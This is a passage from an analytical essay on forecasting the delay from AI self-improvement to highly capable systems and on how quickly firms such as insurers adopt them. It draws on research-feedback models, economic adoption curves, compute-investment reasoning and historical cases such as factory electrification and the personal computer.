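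With Lifland's parameters, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of runs and within three years in 43%, so the median time was above three years. His own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A lognormal distribution matching those two estimates has a median of about 2.1 years. A highly capable system would come before superintelligence, so his view implies a capability delay of less than two years from the Automated Coder.

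The AI Futures Project has since revised its model so that it predicts somewhat slower transitions. The August version simulates the training runs that turn a software improvement into a better AI system, which makes very fast transitions less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also adds minimum and maximum times between the Automated Coder and expert-level AI. He sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for steps that must happen in sequence. To account for hardware automation, he draws a maximum from four equally likely options: two years, five years, ten years or no limit. About half his simulations therefore have to reach expert-level AI within five years of the Automated Coder. These adjustments are judgements about what the model omits, and they affect the results as much as many of its measured inputs.

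### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

Both models describe what happens after AI takes over coding or research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They draw AI progress as a network in which algorithms affect capabilities, and capabilities affect how fast researchers improve algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities of its links.

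They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if AI capabilities would keep growing faster without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This requires

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

The first term corresponds to r. In Forethought's model, research labour rises in proportion to software quality, so the other two terms together equal 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume full automation, so they have to estimate the other terms.

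For the first term, algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research inputs have grown at about the same rate, which gives a return of 1. The estimate measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, and the estimate assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms does the same. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

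The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, the gain is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 4.5-point increase raises research productivity by roughly half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because engineers probably overstate their gains and their labour is only one input to research.

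The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress. Using that figure and changing nothing else doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so a 9% gain would be enough. Research inputs may also have grown much faster than threefold since coding agents arrived, which would raise the threshold again. A note for METR by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

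The paper gives no delay in months. Its estimate means the short delays in Forethought's model should not be counted from today's partial automation. If feedback is still below the threshold, the time to a highly capable system depends largely on how quickly companies add compute, data and researchers. But the feedback appears to be getting stronger, and it could cross the threshold before AI fully automates research.

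### Experiments need computing power

A laboratory with a million automated researchers still has to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, extra thinking will not speed up research by much.

How much limited compute slows the loop depends on how easily labour can replace it. In Forethought's model, the two are fairly good substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If both have equal weight, 900 times as much labour raises the total research input 30-fold, and losses from parallel work cut the speed-up to about 15. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in labour only doubles the research input, because 1/(0.5/900 + 0.5) ≈ 2. Adding more labour would then have almost no effect, and the loop would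 stop however capable the AI became.

Nobody has measured this elasticity well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites earlier work in which two of its co-authors tried to infer it from changes in relative prices, but calls the findings inconclusive. Davidson and Houlden report indirect evidence from AI researchers, who thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. With some further assumptions, this implies the automated workforce would speed up software progress 21-fold. But the researchers were imagining a modest change to their own work, whereas the 21-fold estimate is for a workforce hundreds of times larger sharing the same chips.

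Defenders of fast feedback reply that researchers would adapt to scarce compute by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and stopping failing runs earlier. Lifland adds that a laboratory with abundant labour could move into research that needs less compute, a shift his model leaves out. These replies support some speed-up beyond what today's working methods would allow, but they do not justify assuming an elasticity of 1 for every increase in labour.

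Testing algorithms at a fixed scale also poses a problem. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that much algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm gives no benefit until a company has enough chips to use it, so the benefits of a sudden jump in algorithms would have to wait for new data centres. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation: researchers designed algorithms for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, researchers might find more improvements that work on existing chips.

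More capable AI can also earn money to buy chips. This economic loop could restart progress after the software loop stalls, but building data centres takes longer than copying software. Cunningham and colleagues note that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. If a highly capable system needs more chips than the laboratory has at RSI onset, the capability delay includes the time to get them.

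### Easy gains run out

AI agents already find real improvements to algorithms, but this may not mean that they can continue without people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. The share of possible improvements that remains is

λ × e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hx)

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x and y are spending on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which they find improvements. Only spending on people reduces the second term.

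Suppose agents can reach 60% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people (h = 0.1 and a = 1). After one unit of spending, agents working alone leave 62% of the improvements unfound, while people working alone leave 90%. After ten units, agents leave 40%, the share they cannot reach, and people leave 37%. A company would use agents first and then return to paying people, so each new model would bring a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster rate.

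Evidence from early 2026 fits this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% more efficient. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, two AI-assisted improvements each cut training time by roughly 1%, while an optimiser invented by people cut it by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that what agents could find in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work, and running a second agent did not double that amount.

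In METR tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents' progress on the same kind of problem roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The newest models are more recent than all of this evidence and may reach a higher level, so the evidence is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to where it levels off now.

The apple-picking model allows self-improvement, because each generation of agents can use the last one's gains to reach further up the tree. The process sustains itself if one extra unit of reach yields enough improvements to extend the next generation's reach by more than one unit. If the extension is less than one unit, the gains shrink with each generation, as they do when the reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is below 1. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents'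 reach, which nobody knows in advance.

Progress in this model comes in generations, so the capability delay is the number of generations needed multiplied by the time each one takes. For example, if it took ten generations of three months each, the delay would be 2.5 years, however quickly the agents search within each generation.

This objection is weaker after full automation. Forethought starts from an AI that can do everything human researchers can, so by assumption it can find any improvement that they can. But earlier systems may already have found the easy improvements, and Davidson and Houlden accept that this makes their main simulation too optimistic. They built a variant in which AI's contribution grows gradually before full automation, and the broad conclusion still held.

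### Skill at AI research and skill at other work

An AI could become excellent at AI research without becoming good at insurance. This matters more to the insurer than the compute limit, because even a very fast self-improvement loop would be of little use if it produced only better AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect economic output. Improvements in narrow capabilities are enough to accelerate AI research. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them, and on whether that share shrinks. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 20% less to broad capability than the one before, the total gain will never exceed five times the first gain, however many doublings follow. AI research could then keep getting faster while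 AI's progress on other work, such as insurance, almost stopped.

Such a split is plausible because AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer. A laboratory can measure within hours whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but an insurer may need a year to learn whether a change to its claims process was wise. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect rapid gains in software development, mathematics and similar fields before gains in messier work.

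If broad capability needs data that only workplaces can supply, faster research will not remove the wait for that data. For example, if collecting the necessary records takes two years, the research loop takes ten months, and both start at RSI onset, the capability delay is two years. These records would teach the AI how insurance engineering works in general. Time spent learning one insurer's file formats and contracts counts toward the proficiency delay.

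The main reply is that faster AI research could reduce the need for data. Automated researchers might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples or continue learning after deployment. They might also build realistic training environments for office work. Kokotajlo counts data efficiency and learning on the job among the most plausible weaknesses of current methods, but he doubts that AI must overcome them before it can accelerate AI research. He thinks such breakthroughs would follow soon after the acceleration began. Lifland guesses that adding data to the model would lengthen forecasts only a bit.

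This reply is reasonable but untested, and neither of the two main models can be used to test it. Davidson and Houlden represent all of an AI's ability with a single number. The AI Futures Project tracks general capabilities separately but describes its translation from research skill to general skill as very rough. The models are therefore stronger evidence about the time to a superhuman AI researcher than about the time to a system that can do most other cognitive work.

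### Choosing a capability delay

If RSI begins when AI research is fully automated, Forethought's median settings support a delay of 3 to 10 months, provided that research skill carries over to other work. If it begins with the Automated Coder, Lifland's judgement implies a median delay of less than two years. If it begins when AI doubles coding speed, the delay could be nearly four years, because Kokotajlo's figures put that point about 21 months before the Automated Coder.

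All these figures assume that nobody deliberately slows the work. Davidson and Houlden exclude pauses for safety checks, and the AI Futures Project now forecasts the fastest technically feasible progress. If each of eight software doublings required a new model, and the laboratory waited 14 days before using each one for research, as Anthropic plans to do, the waits would total 3.7 months. That is longer than the 2.7 months the doublings take at Forethought's median settings.

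The delay also needs a wider spread than in the insurer's example, which used a sigma of 0.8 for every stage. The lognormal that matches Lifland's two probabilities has a sigma of about 1.4, though it describes the time to superintelligence, and the time to a highly capable system may be less uncertain. If the insurer's one-year capability delay had a sigma of 1.4, it would account for about two-thirds of the variance in the total instead of 7%, mostly because of rare cases in which the loop stalls for many years.

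## Economic models of the time firms take to adopt AI

In the worked example, half of all insurers have the highly capable system in production three years after its release. Economists who model the spread of AI usually plot the share of firms, or of tasks, that has switched by each date, and rarely assume a single delay like this one. The length of the delay in their models depends on which share is chosen.

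### The adoption curve

The usual choice is the logistic curve:

F(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(t − t50)))

Here F(t) is the share of firms that have adopted the technology by time t, t50 is the date when that share reaches half, and k sets the speed of adoption. The curve is S-shaped because the share grows at a rate of k × F × (1 − F). Few firms adopt at first because there are few users to learn from, and few adopt at the end because hardly any non-users remain.

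The odds of adoption, F/(1 − F), grow by a factor of e^k every year. Going from 10% to 90% adoption raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln(81)/k ≈ 4.39/k years, or about 5.5 years at k = 0.8 a year.

If insurers follow this curve with k = 0.8 and half of them have the system in production three years after release, a tenth will have it after three months and nine-tenths after five years and nine months. All three are correct adoption delays for the same product in the same industry, so a figure for the delay is meaningful only if the share of firms is specified.

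The same curve has 8% of insurers using the system in production on the day of release, because a logistic curve never reaches zero. This is reasonable if those insurers already use earlier systems and can switch to the new one immediately. If only 1% can do that and half still adopt within three years, k has to be about 1.5, and the industry goes from 10% to 90% adoption in under three years.

This spread between early and late insurers is separate from the forecaster's uncertainty in the earlier calculation. Even if a forecaster knew exactly when half of insurers would have adopted AI, individual insurers would still adopt it years apart.

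### What AI can do and what firms have it do

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, uses a logistic curve to represent what the paper calls a diffusion wedge, the gap between the tasks AI could perform and the tasks firms actually give it. The share of tasks that firms automate is

d(t) × s(t), where d(t) = c/(1 + exp(−κ(t − t0)))

In this formula, s(t) is the share of tasks that AI could technically do, d(t) is the fraction of those that firms hand over, c is the ceiling on that fraction, t0 is the date when d(t) reaches half the ceiling, and κ is the speed of adoption (k in the simpler curve). Firms hand over fewer tasks than AI could do because they have to check the output, carry the liability and connect the system to everything else they run. Chen sets c at 0.80 and long-run s at 0.60, so firms eventually automate 48% of all tasks and people keep another 12%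 that AI could have done.

Chen sets κ at 2.0. If that is a yearly rate, like the model's other rates, firms go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in 2.2 years. Chen's only stated basis for the number is "enterprise adoption lag". A fast curve suits the paper's stress test of whether rapid automation could cut wages and spending enough to cause a financial crisis, but it is less suitable for estimating when an insurer will adopt AI.

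The model also contains a loop in which displaced workers spend less, firms' margins shrink and firms automate more to save money. But in the equations this loop lowers labour's share of income directly and leaves κ unchanged, so the model cannot show how much a recession would shorten the adoption delay. According to Chen, the depth of the crisis depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how quickly new work for people appears.

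Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use slower curves. They describe AI's effect on the economy with three quantities: the share of tasks that AI affects (m), the fraction of the work in those tasks that people or firms do with AI (d), and the gain each time they use it (a, in logarithms). To a first approximation, AI raises productivity by

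0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle scenario for 2030 this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

Korinek and colleagues set d at 10% in mid-2026 and assume a value for the start of 2030. These two points determine k, the speed of the curve. In the middle scenario, the odds rise sixfold in three and a half years, from 0.11 to 0.67, so k is ln(6)/3.5 = 0.51. The last three rows of the table show the same calculation for every scenario.

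| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Implied k (per year) | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Years from 10% to 50% | 9.5 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
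| Years from 10% to 90% | 19 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Adoption matters as much as capability in these results. If AI were as capable as in the extreme scenario but firms used it only as widely as in the modest one, the first-order productivity gain would fall from about 14% to about 5%.

The insurer's three years from release to adoption by half of the industry matches the extreme scenario if 10% of insurers are ready on the first day. If only 1% are ready, the delay is about six years at the extreme scenario's speed and nine at the middle scenario's. The share of firms that can switch immediately therefore affects the delay about as much as the choice of scenario does.

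These speeds need adjusting before they are applied to the insurer, because the curve counts pieces of work and the adoption delay counts firms. Korinek and colleagues chose 10% as their starting value even though a Census Bureau survey found 18% of firms using AI in late 2025, because firms that have AI use it for few of their tasks. Half of all firms will therefore adopt AI before firms do half of the suitable work with it. However, the survey counts any use of AI, which is much less demanding than production use in a senior engineer's role.

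The 2030 values are also assumptions. Korinek and colleagues chose them to fall below the recent uptake of language models and to allow for the slower spread of earlier technologies. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults to predict how much people will actually use AI in 2030, as a share of the work it can do. The median answer was 40%, the same as in the middle scenario. The middle half of the answers ranged from 22% to 61%, which implies that this share would take about 6 to 17 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

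A more important limit for a calculation that starts from recursive self-improvement is that the scenarios specify only the average use of AI across all the tasks it affects, so they give no separate delay for a task that AI first becomes able to do in 2029. Korinek and colleagues also put any gains from self-improvement into the assumed path of a. In their model, a faster research loop would make each use of AI more productive, but firms would not adopt AI sooner unless someone also changed the path of d.

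### Building the capacity to serve everyone

An insurer that is ready to adopt AI still needs an AI lab with enough chips to serve it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation and economic growth, focuses on this constraint. In the model, investment pays for chips, data centres and research, which determine how much effective computing power the economy has. That computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. The extra output from automation then funds more investment.

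An adjustment cost on building up computing power and other capital slows this loop. In a common textbook form, adding an amount I to a stock K costs an extra (φ/2) × (I/K)² × K on top of the price of the equipment, where φ sets the size of the extra cost. With φ = 2, doubling the stock in one year costs an extra 100% of the original stock's value. Doubling it over two years, at 41% a year, costs an extra 41% in total. Each additional data centre costs more the faster the expansion, so it pays to spread construction out even when demand is already there.

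In GATE, a single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, so the model leaves out the need to persuade an insurer to buy AI. It can therefore show how long the economy takes to build the capacity for automation, but not how long firms take to reorganise around it. The insurer faces both delays at the same time, so its total wait is the longer of the two. If the laboratory can serve only a tenth of the insurers that want the system, the rest will have to wait however well they have prepared.

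By default, the planner also knows the future. An optional part of the model removes this foresight and makes the planner unsure how much computing power automation will require. The model's developers expect this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. Real laboratories face the same uncertainty about their customers, and it affects how many chips they order.

### Why some firms may never adopt

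*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models adoption as a choice, whereas a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% assumes that every firm eventually adopts. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable people, whose time is limited. AI agents can take either role. Because computing power is plentiful and human time is scarce, an AI that often needs help uses up a firm's most valuable resource.

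For example, this could make adoption a bad deal for a small insurer. Suppose its engineering team has 100 problems to solve each month. A junior engineer costs $8,000 and solves 95 of them, while an AI system costs $1,000 to run and solves 85. Each unsolved problem takes a senior engineer four hours at $150 an hour.

- With the junior engineer, the month costs $8,000 + 5 × $600 = $11,000.
- With the AI system, it costs $1,000 + 15 × $600 = $10,000.

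The insurer saves $1,000 a month. If installing the system costs $60,000, the insurer needs five years to recover the money and may reasonably decline to install it. An insurer with ten times as many problems and the same installation cost would recover the money in six months.

Adoption by other firms can then turn the small insurer's saving into a loss by changing wages. Ide and Talamàs find that when AI has the knowledge of a routine worker and can act on its own, the most knowledgeable people gain because firms need them to support AI's work, while the least knowledgeable lose. If a senior engineer's time rises to $200 an hour, the AI system costs the small insurer $13,000 a month, compared with $12,000 for the junior engineer. A fall in junior pay would widen the gap.

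This argument is strongest for a system that still passes many problems to people. When AI has the knowledge of experts, Ide and Talamàs find that the least knowledgeable people turn to it for help, and some former experts move into routine work. A highly capable system is closer to this case, so it should need much less of the senior engineer's time. A very small insurer might still find installation too expensive.

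Regulation could produce another kind of partial adoption. Ide and Talamàs also study AI that can only advise, either because it cannot work alone or because the law forbids it. In their model, total output is lower than with autonomous AI, but the least knowledgeable people gain more because AI helps them without competing with them. If regulators allowed AI only to advise on pricing code, every insurer might use AI while its engineers continued to do the work.

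A ceiling has little effect on the delay unless it is close to the chosen share. With k = 0.8 and a ceiling of 80%, adoption reaches half of all insurers about eight months after the curve's midpoint. With a ceiling of 55%, it takes almost three years after the midpoint, and with a ceiling of 50%, adoption never reaches half. An analyst who is unsure whether the ceiling is 45% or 60% should therefore assign a probability to the adoption stage never finishing.

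### How much of the delay capability can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, liability and the reorganisation of firms to take years, regardless of what AI can do. A better model does not speed up a regulator's review or a court's decision about who pays for a wrongly rejected insurance claim. Chen rates the regulatory barriers in insurance broking as high because of licensing, and notes that customers and regulators require an accountable person behind underwriting decisions. Contracts for existing software can also bind firms for several years.

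Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposite to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He called diffusion "cope", an excuse people use when a model cannot do something. If AI could really do people's jobs, he argued, firms would adopt it more easily than they hire people. A new AI worker can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with its copies, and a firm that has vetted one copy can add as many more as it needs. Hiring a person is slower and riskier, yet firms do it constantly and pay more than $50 trillion in wages.

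This view implies that a system able to work like a remote employee would need little special integration. Amodei described how such a system might edit a podcast by operating a computer, studying earlier episodes and their edits, and asking the staff questions. An insurer could give it the same screens and documents a contractor gets. Much of the work that firms now do to connect AI to their old software would disappear.

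The comparison with hiring leaves out some of the arrangements firms already have for people. An insurer has employment contracts, disciplinary rules and insurance for its engineers' mistakes, and it would need new equivalents for AI. Vetting also differs because every copy of a model is alike. If a model misreads a pricing rule, fifty copies can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas fifty engineers probably would not.

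Amodei replied that some delay remains even when capability is not the obstacle. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is easy to set up. Developers at large companies have no technical reason to start using it later than those at start-ups, but large companies are many months behind. Their lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool, and executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million on it. Managers then have to plan how 3,000 developers will adopt it.

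This is useful evidence because both groups have the same product, so differences in capability cannot explain the gap. But Amodei's company sells the tool, and he gave no figures for the gap. The evidence is also about a coding tool, which leaves a firm's engineers in charge of the result. A firm that hands a whole role to AI also has to decide who is responsible for the work.

Patel and Amodei partly agreed. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown. Amodei agreed that the AI of early 2026 was not close to replacing people generally, and said that everyone in the room would know if it were. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly. Adoption could therefore have been slow so far because AI was not capable enough, as Patel thinks, and a highly capable system could still take time to spread, as Amodei expects.

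Amodei's main evidence for fast adoption is Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Early in a logistic curve, the share of adopters grows by a factor of about e^k a year. If revenue grew in proportion to the share of firms using AI, tenfold growth would mean k = 2.3, slightly higher than in Chen's curve, and adoption would rise from 10% to 90% of firms in under two years. But revenue also grows when existing customers use more AI or when Anthropic takes customers from its rivals, so the true k for firms must be lower.

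He guessed that even with AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center", revenue would grow perhaps three- to fivefold a year, or tenfold, once it was in the hundreds of billions of dollars. By the same conversion, these rates correspond to a climb from 10% to 90% in roughly two to four years. Revenue growth overstates how fast AI spreads among firms, so two years is better treated as a lower limit than as a central estimate.

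### New firms and slow incumbents

Another argument for fast change is that new firms built around AI can take customers from existing firms that do not adapt. The new firms' market share also follows a logistic curve, with k equal to their growth rate minus the incumbents'. Suppose AI-based insurers start with 1% of the market and double their business every year while the incumbents' business stays flat. Then k = ln(2) = 0.69, and the new firms reach half of the market after ln(99)/0.69 = 6.6 years. If they triple their business every year, they reach half after 4.2 years.

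Both figures are longer than the three years the worked example allows for ordinary adoption. It is also hard for an insurer to grow this fast, because it needs licences and enough capital to back its policies. Software companies and marketing agencies face fewer such limits, so displacement could matter sooner in those industries.

Competition may have more effect through fear, because an incumbent that expects to lose customers can adopt AI before it loses any. Amodei reported that many large companies were already taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code sooner. If enough incumbents respond this way, k rises for the whole industry even though new firms stay small.

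New firms also complicate the advice to weight adoption by employment. An AI-based insurer with 10% of the market might employ only 1% of the industry's engineers. If half the market moved to such firms, most of the remaining engineers could be at insurers that had not adopted AI. The employment-weighted share would then look low even though many engineers had lost their jobs. Each firm should therefore be weighted by the number of engineers it employed, or would have needed, before AI.

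### How the delay affects orders for computing power

A laboratory has to bet on the adoption delay when it orders computing power. Amodei thought in February 2026 that a "country of geniuses" could exist within one to two years. He was much less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, and said it could take one year, two, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports that Anthropic has to order computing power before it knows how many customers will come, because building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in 2025, it would reach $1 trillion in 2027, and in theory Anthropic could order about that much computing power. But 2027 revenue would be $250 billion if growth were fivefold, or $100 billion if tenfold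 growth arrived a year late. Amodei said that a company that had bought $1 trillion of computing power would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue.

Amodei therefore orders less capacity and accepts that Anthropic may be unable to serve everyone if the adoption delay is shorter than expected. He later said that revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about 80-fold a year, when the company had planned for tenfold growth.

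A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each dollar of computing power brings in $1.50 if customers use it and nothing if they do not. A company that orders a dollar too little misses 50 cents of profit, and one that orders a dollar too much loses the dollar. The company maximizes its expected profit by ordering an amount such that the chance of demand falling below it is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one-third.

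If demand grows tenfold a year and the laboratory's forecast of its timing has a standard deviation of one year, the laboratory would order only 37% of the capacity that the median forecast calls for. The possibility of bankruptcy would reduce the order further. If demand then arrives on the median schedule, the laboratory has only as much capacity as its customers wanted five months earlier. Uncertainty about the adoption delay could thus add several months to the delay.

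## How long earlier technologies took to change firms

Most of the economic models assume a speed of adoption. Researchers can estimate one from earlier technologies that firms have finished adopting, but not yet from AI. However, they choose different start and end points when measuring the lag, so two published lags for the same technology can differ by decades.

### Electricity in the factory

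The best-known case is Paul David's comparison of computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Computers were spreading faster than dynamos had at a comparable stage, but productivity growth was still slow. David explained that electricity had also taken decades to raise productivity, because factories had to change before they could make good use of it.

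In a factory without electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this constrained production. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work went in. All the shafting turned all day even if few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. Factories moved away from this arrangement in three steps:

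1. A large electric motor replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. Smaller motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Departments could then run independently, and a factory's wings could point in any direction.
3. Each machine got its own motor. The shafts disappeared, so managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead.

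Driving machines in groups with electric motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy for the machines made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was well under 1% of the total. Reorganising the factory mattered far more. Around 1901, manufacturers often reported that it raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were their own estimates, but they explain why a mill that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained so little.

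Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. According to Devine, electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Their share passed half around 1919, about 37 years after Edison's first sales. Manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% in the ten years before 1919 and by 72% in the ten years after. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) cites estimates that electricity accounts for a quarter to a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) in the 1920s.

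Firms spent part of those 37 years waiting for a better product. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 large factories could still drive their machinery more cheaply with steam. This time would count as capability delay, not adoption delay. Adoption delay is better measured from 1894, when the first all-electric cotton mill began operating in South Carolina.

In Damron's records of 714 cotton mills in neighbouring North Carolina, 5% used electricity in 1905 and 83% did in 1926. A logistic curve through these two points has a k of 0.22 a year, reaches 50% in late 1918 and takes about 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. The adoption delay for half of these mills was therefore about 25 years. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues implies almost the same k. Damron's figures count any use of electric power, so the share of mills that had also reorganised production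 was probably lower.

David attributed the slow spread largely to old factories that still worked and were not worth replacing. Damron finds evidence for this and for two other obstacles. Mills with sunk investments in water power were less likely to electrify than mills that ran on steam. Factories owned by corporations were more likely to electrify than those owned by individuals or partnerships, probably because corporations could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid was still limited. Factories that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so the delay does not mean that electricity was of little use.

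### The personal computer

The personal computer is a closer precedent, because offices did not need new buildings to use it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, reports an analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs, who tracked productivity across industries. She found that computing slightly reduced productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years, and the effect peaked in year 12 at roughly 0.6 percentage points.

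Lichtenberg counts these years from the computer's launch in 1981. The same count from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the first clear gains from AI in about 2030 and the peak in about 2034. But if the count starts in 1981, the effect of computers peaked in 1993, several years before the boom appeared in national statistics. The peak would fit the date of the boom better if Peng's count starts when an industry invests in the technology. In that case, the count for many industries began after 2022.

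Peng says the lag occurred because chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, many applications needed a critical mass of users, and firms had to reorganise. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and organisational change. Firms did not increase their spending on reorganisation much until the mid-1990s, and the industries that spent the most on it gained the most.

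Although the lag was shorter for computers than for electricity, computers were not easier to absorb in every respect. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) finds that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era and that electricity spread more broadly.

### Why productivity can fall first

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the term "productivity J-curve" for a dip in measured productivity followed by a rise. They attribute the pattern partly to accounting. A firm that adopts a major technology spends time on training, new procedures and better data. These are assets because they will help the firm produce more later, but official statistics leave most of them out of output, so the firm appears to produce less with the same labour. When these assets later raise output, productivity appears to rise by more than it really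 has, because the statistics also leave them out of capital.

Suppose an insurer produces $100 million of services a year. For four years it moves staff whose work is worth $5 million a year from ordinary business to redesigning its processes. Measured output falls to $95 million and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the staff are also adding $5 million a year to the value of an asset, the new processes. The staff then return to ordinary work, and the new processes add $8 million a year to output, which puts measured productivity 8% above its starting level. If wear and a normal return on the $20 million asset cost $3 million a year, the true gain is about 5%.

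This insurer recovers its $20 million six and a half years after it starts, but the work itself may have changed much earlier, perhaps in the second or third year. A productivity lag can therefore be longer than the delay until AI does a given job, even when nothing has gone wrong. Productivity can also rise before AI does the job, for example if better tools help a firm's engineers produce more while the senior engineers' role remains.

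Productivity may not recover in the way the J-curve describes. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) warns that firms can spend years on uses of a technology that turn out to be dead ends. At first, a dip in productivity looks much the same whether or not the investment will eventually succeed.

### Arrival in a country

The longest lags in this literature measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, which happens before most firms there use it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that they arrived an average of 45 years after their invention.

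They infer the arrival date from the way use grows. A simplified version of the curve, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, present it, is

log of use = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The logarithm rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates when it arrived. The constant a partly reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. A country can therefore have a short lag and still make little use of it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found exactly this pattern: poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how widely they used them.

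Newer technologies tend to arrive sooner. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. But some newer technologies also had long lags, such as 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power.

Extending the trend to AI gives very different answers depending on the sample. In advanced economies, the lag shrinks by about 0.7% for each later year of invention, which implies about 10 years for a technology invented in 2022. The trend for technologies invented after 1990 implies about 1 year, but it rests on only 12 observations, all for mobile networks. Neither number is an estimate of when half of insurers will use a highly capable system. An insurer in the country where the system's developer is based may be able to buy it on the day of release.

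### Profit and the spread of hybrid corn

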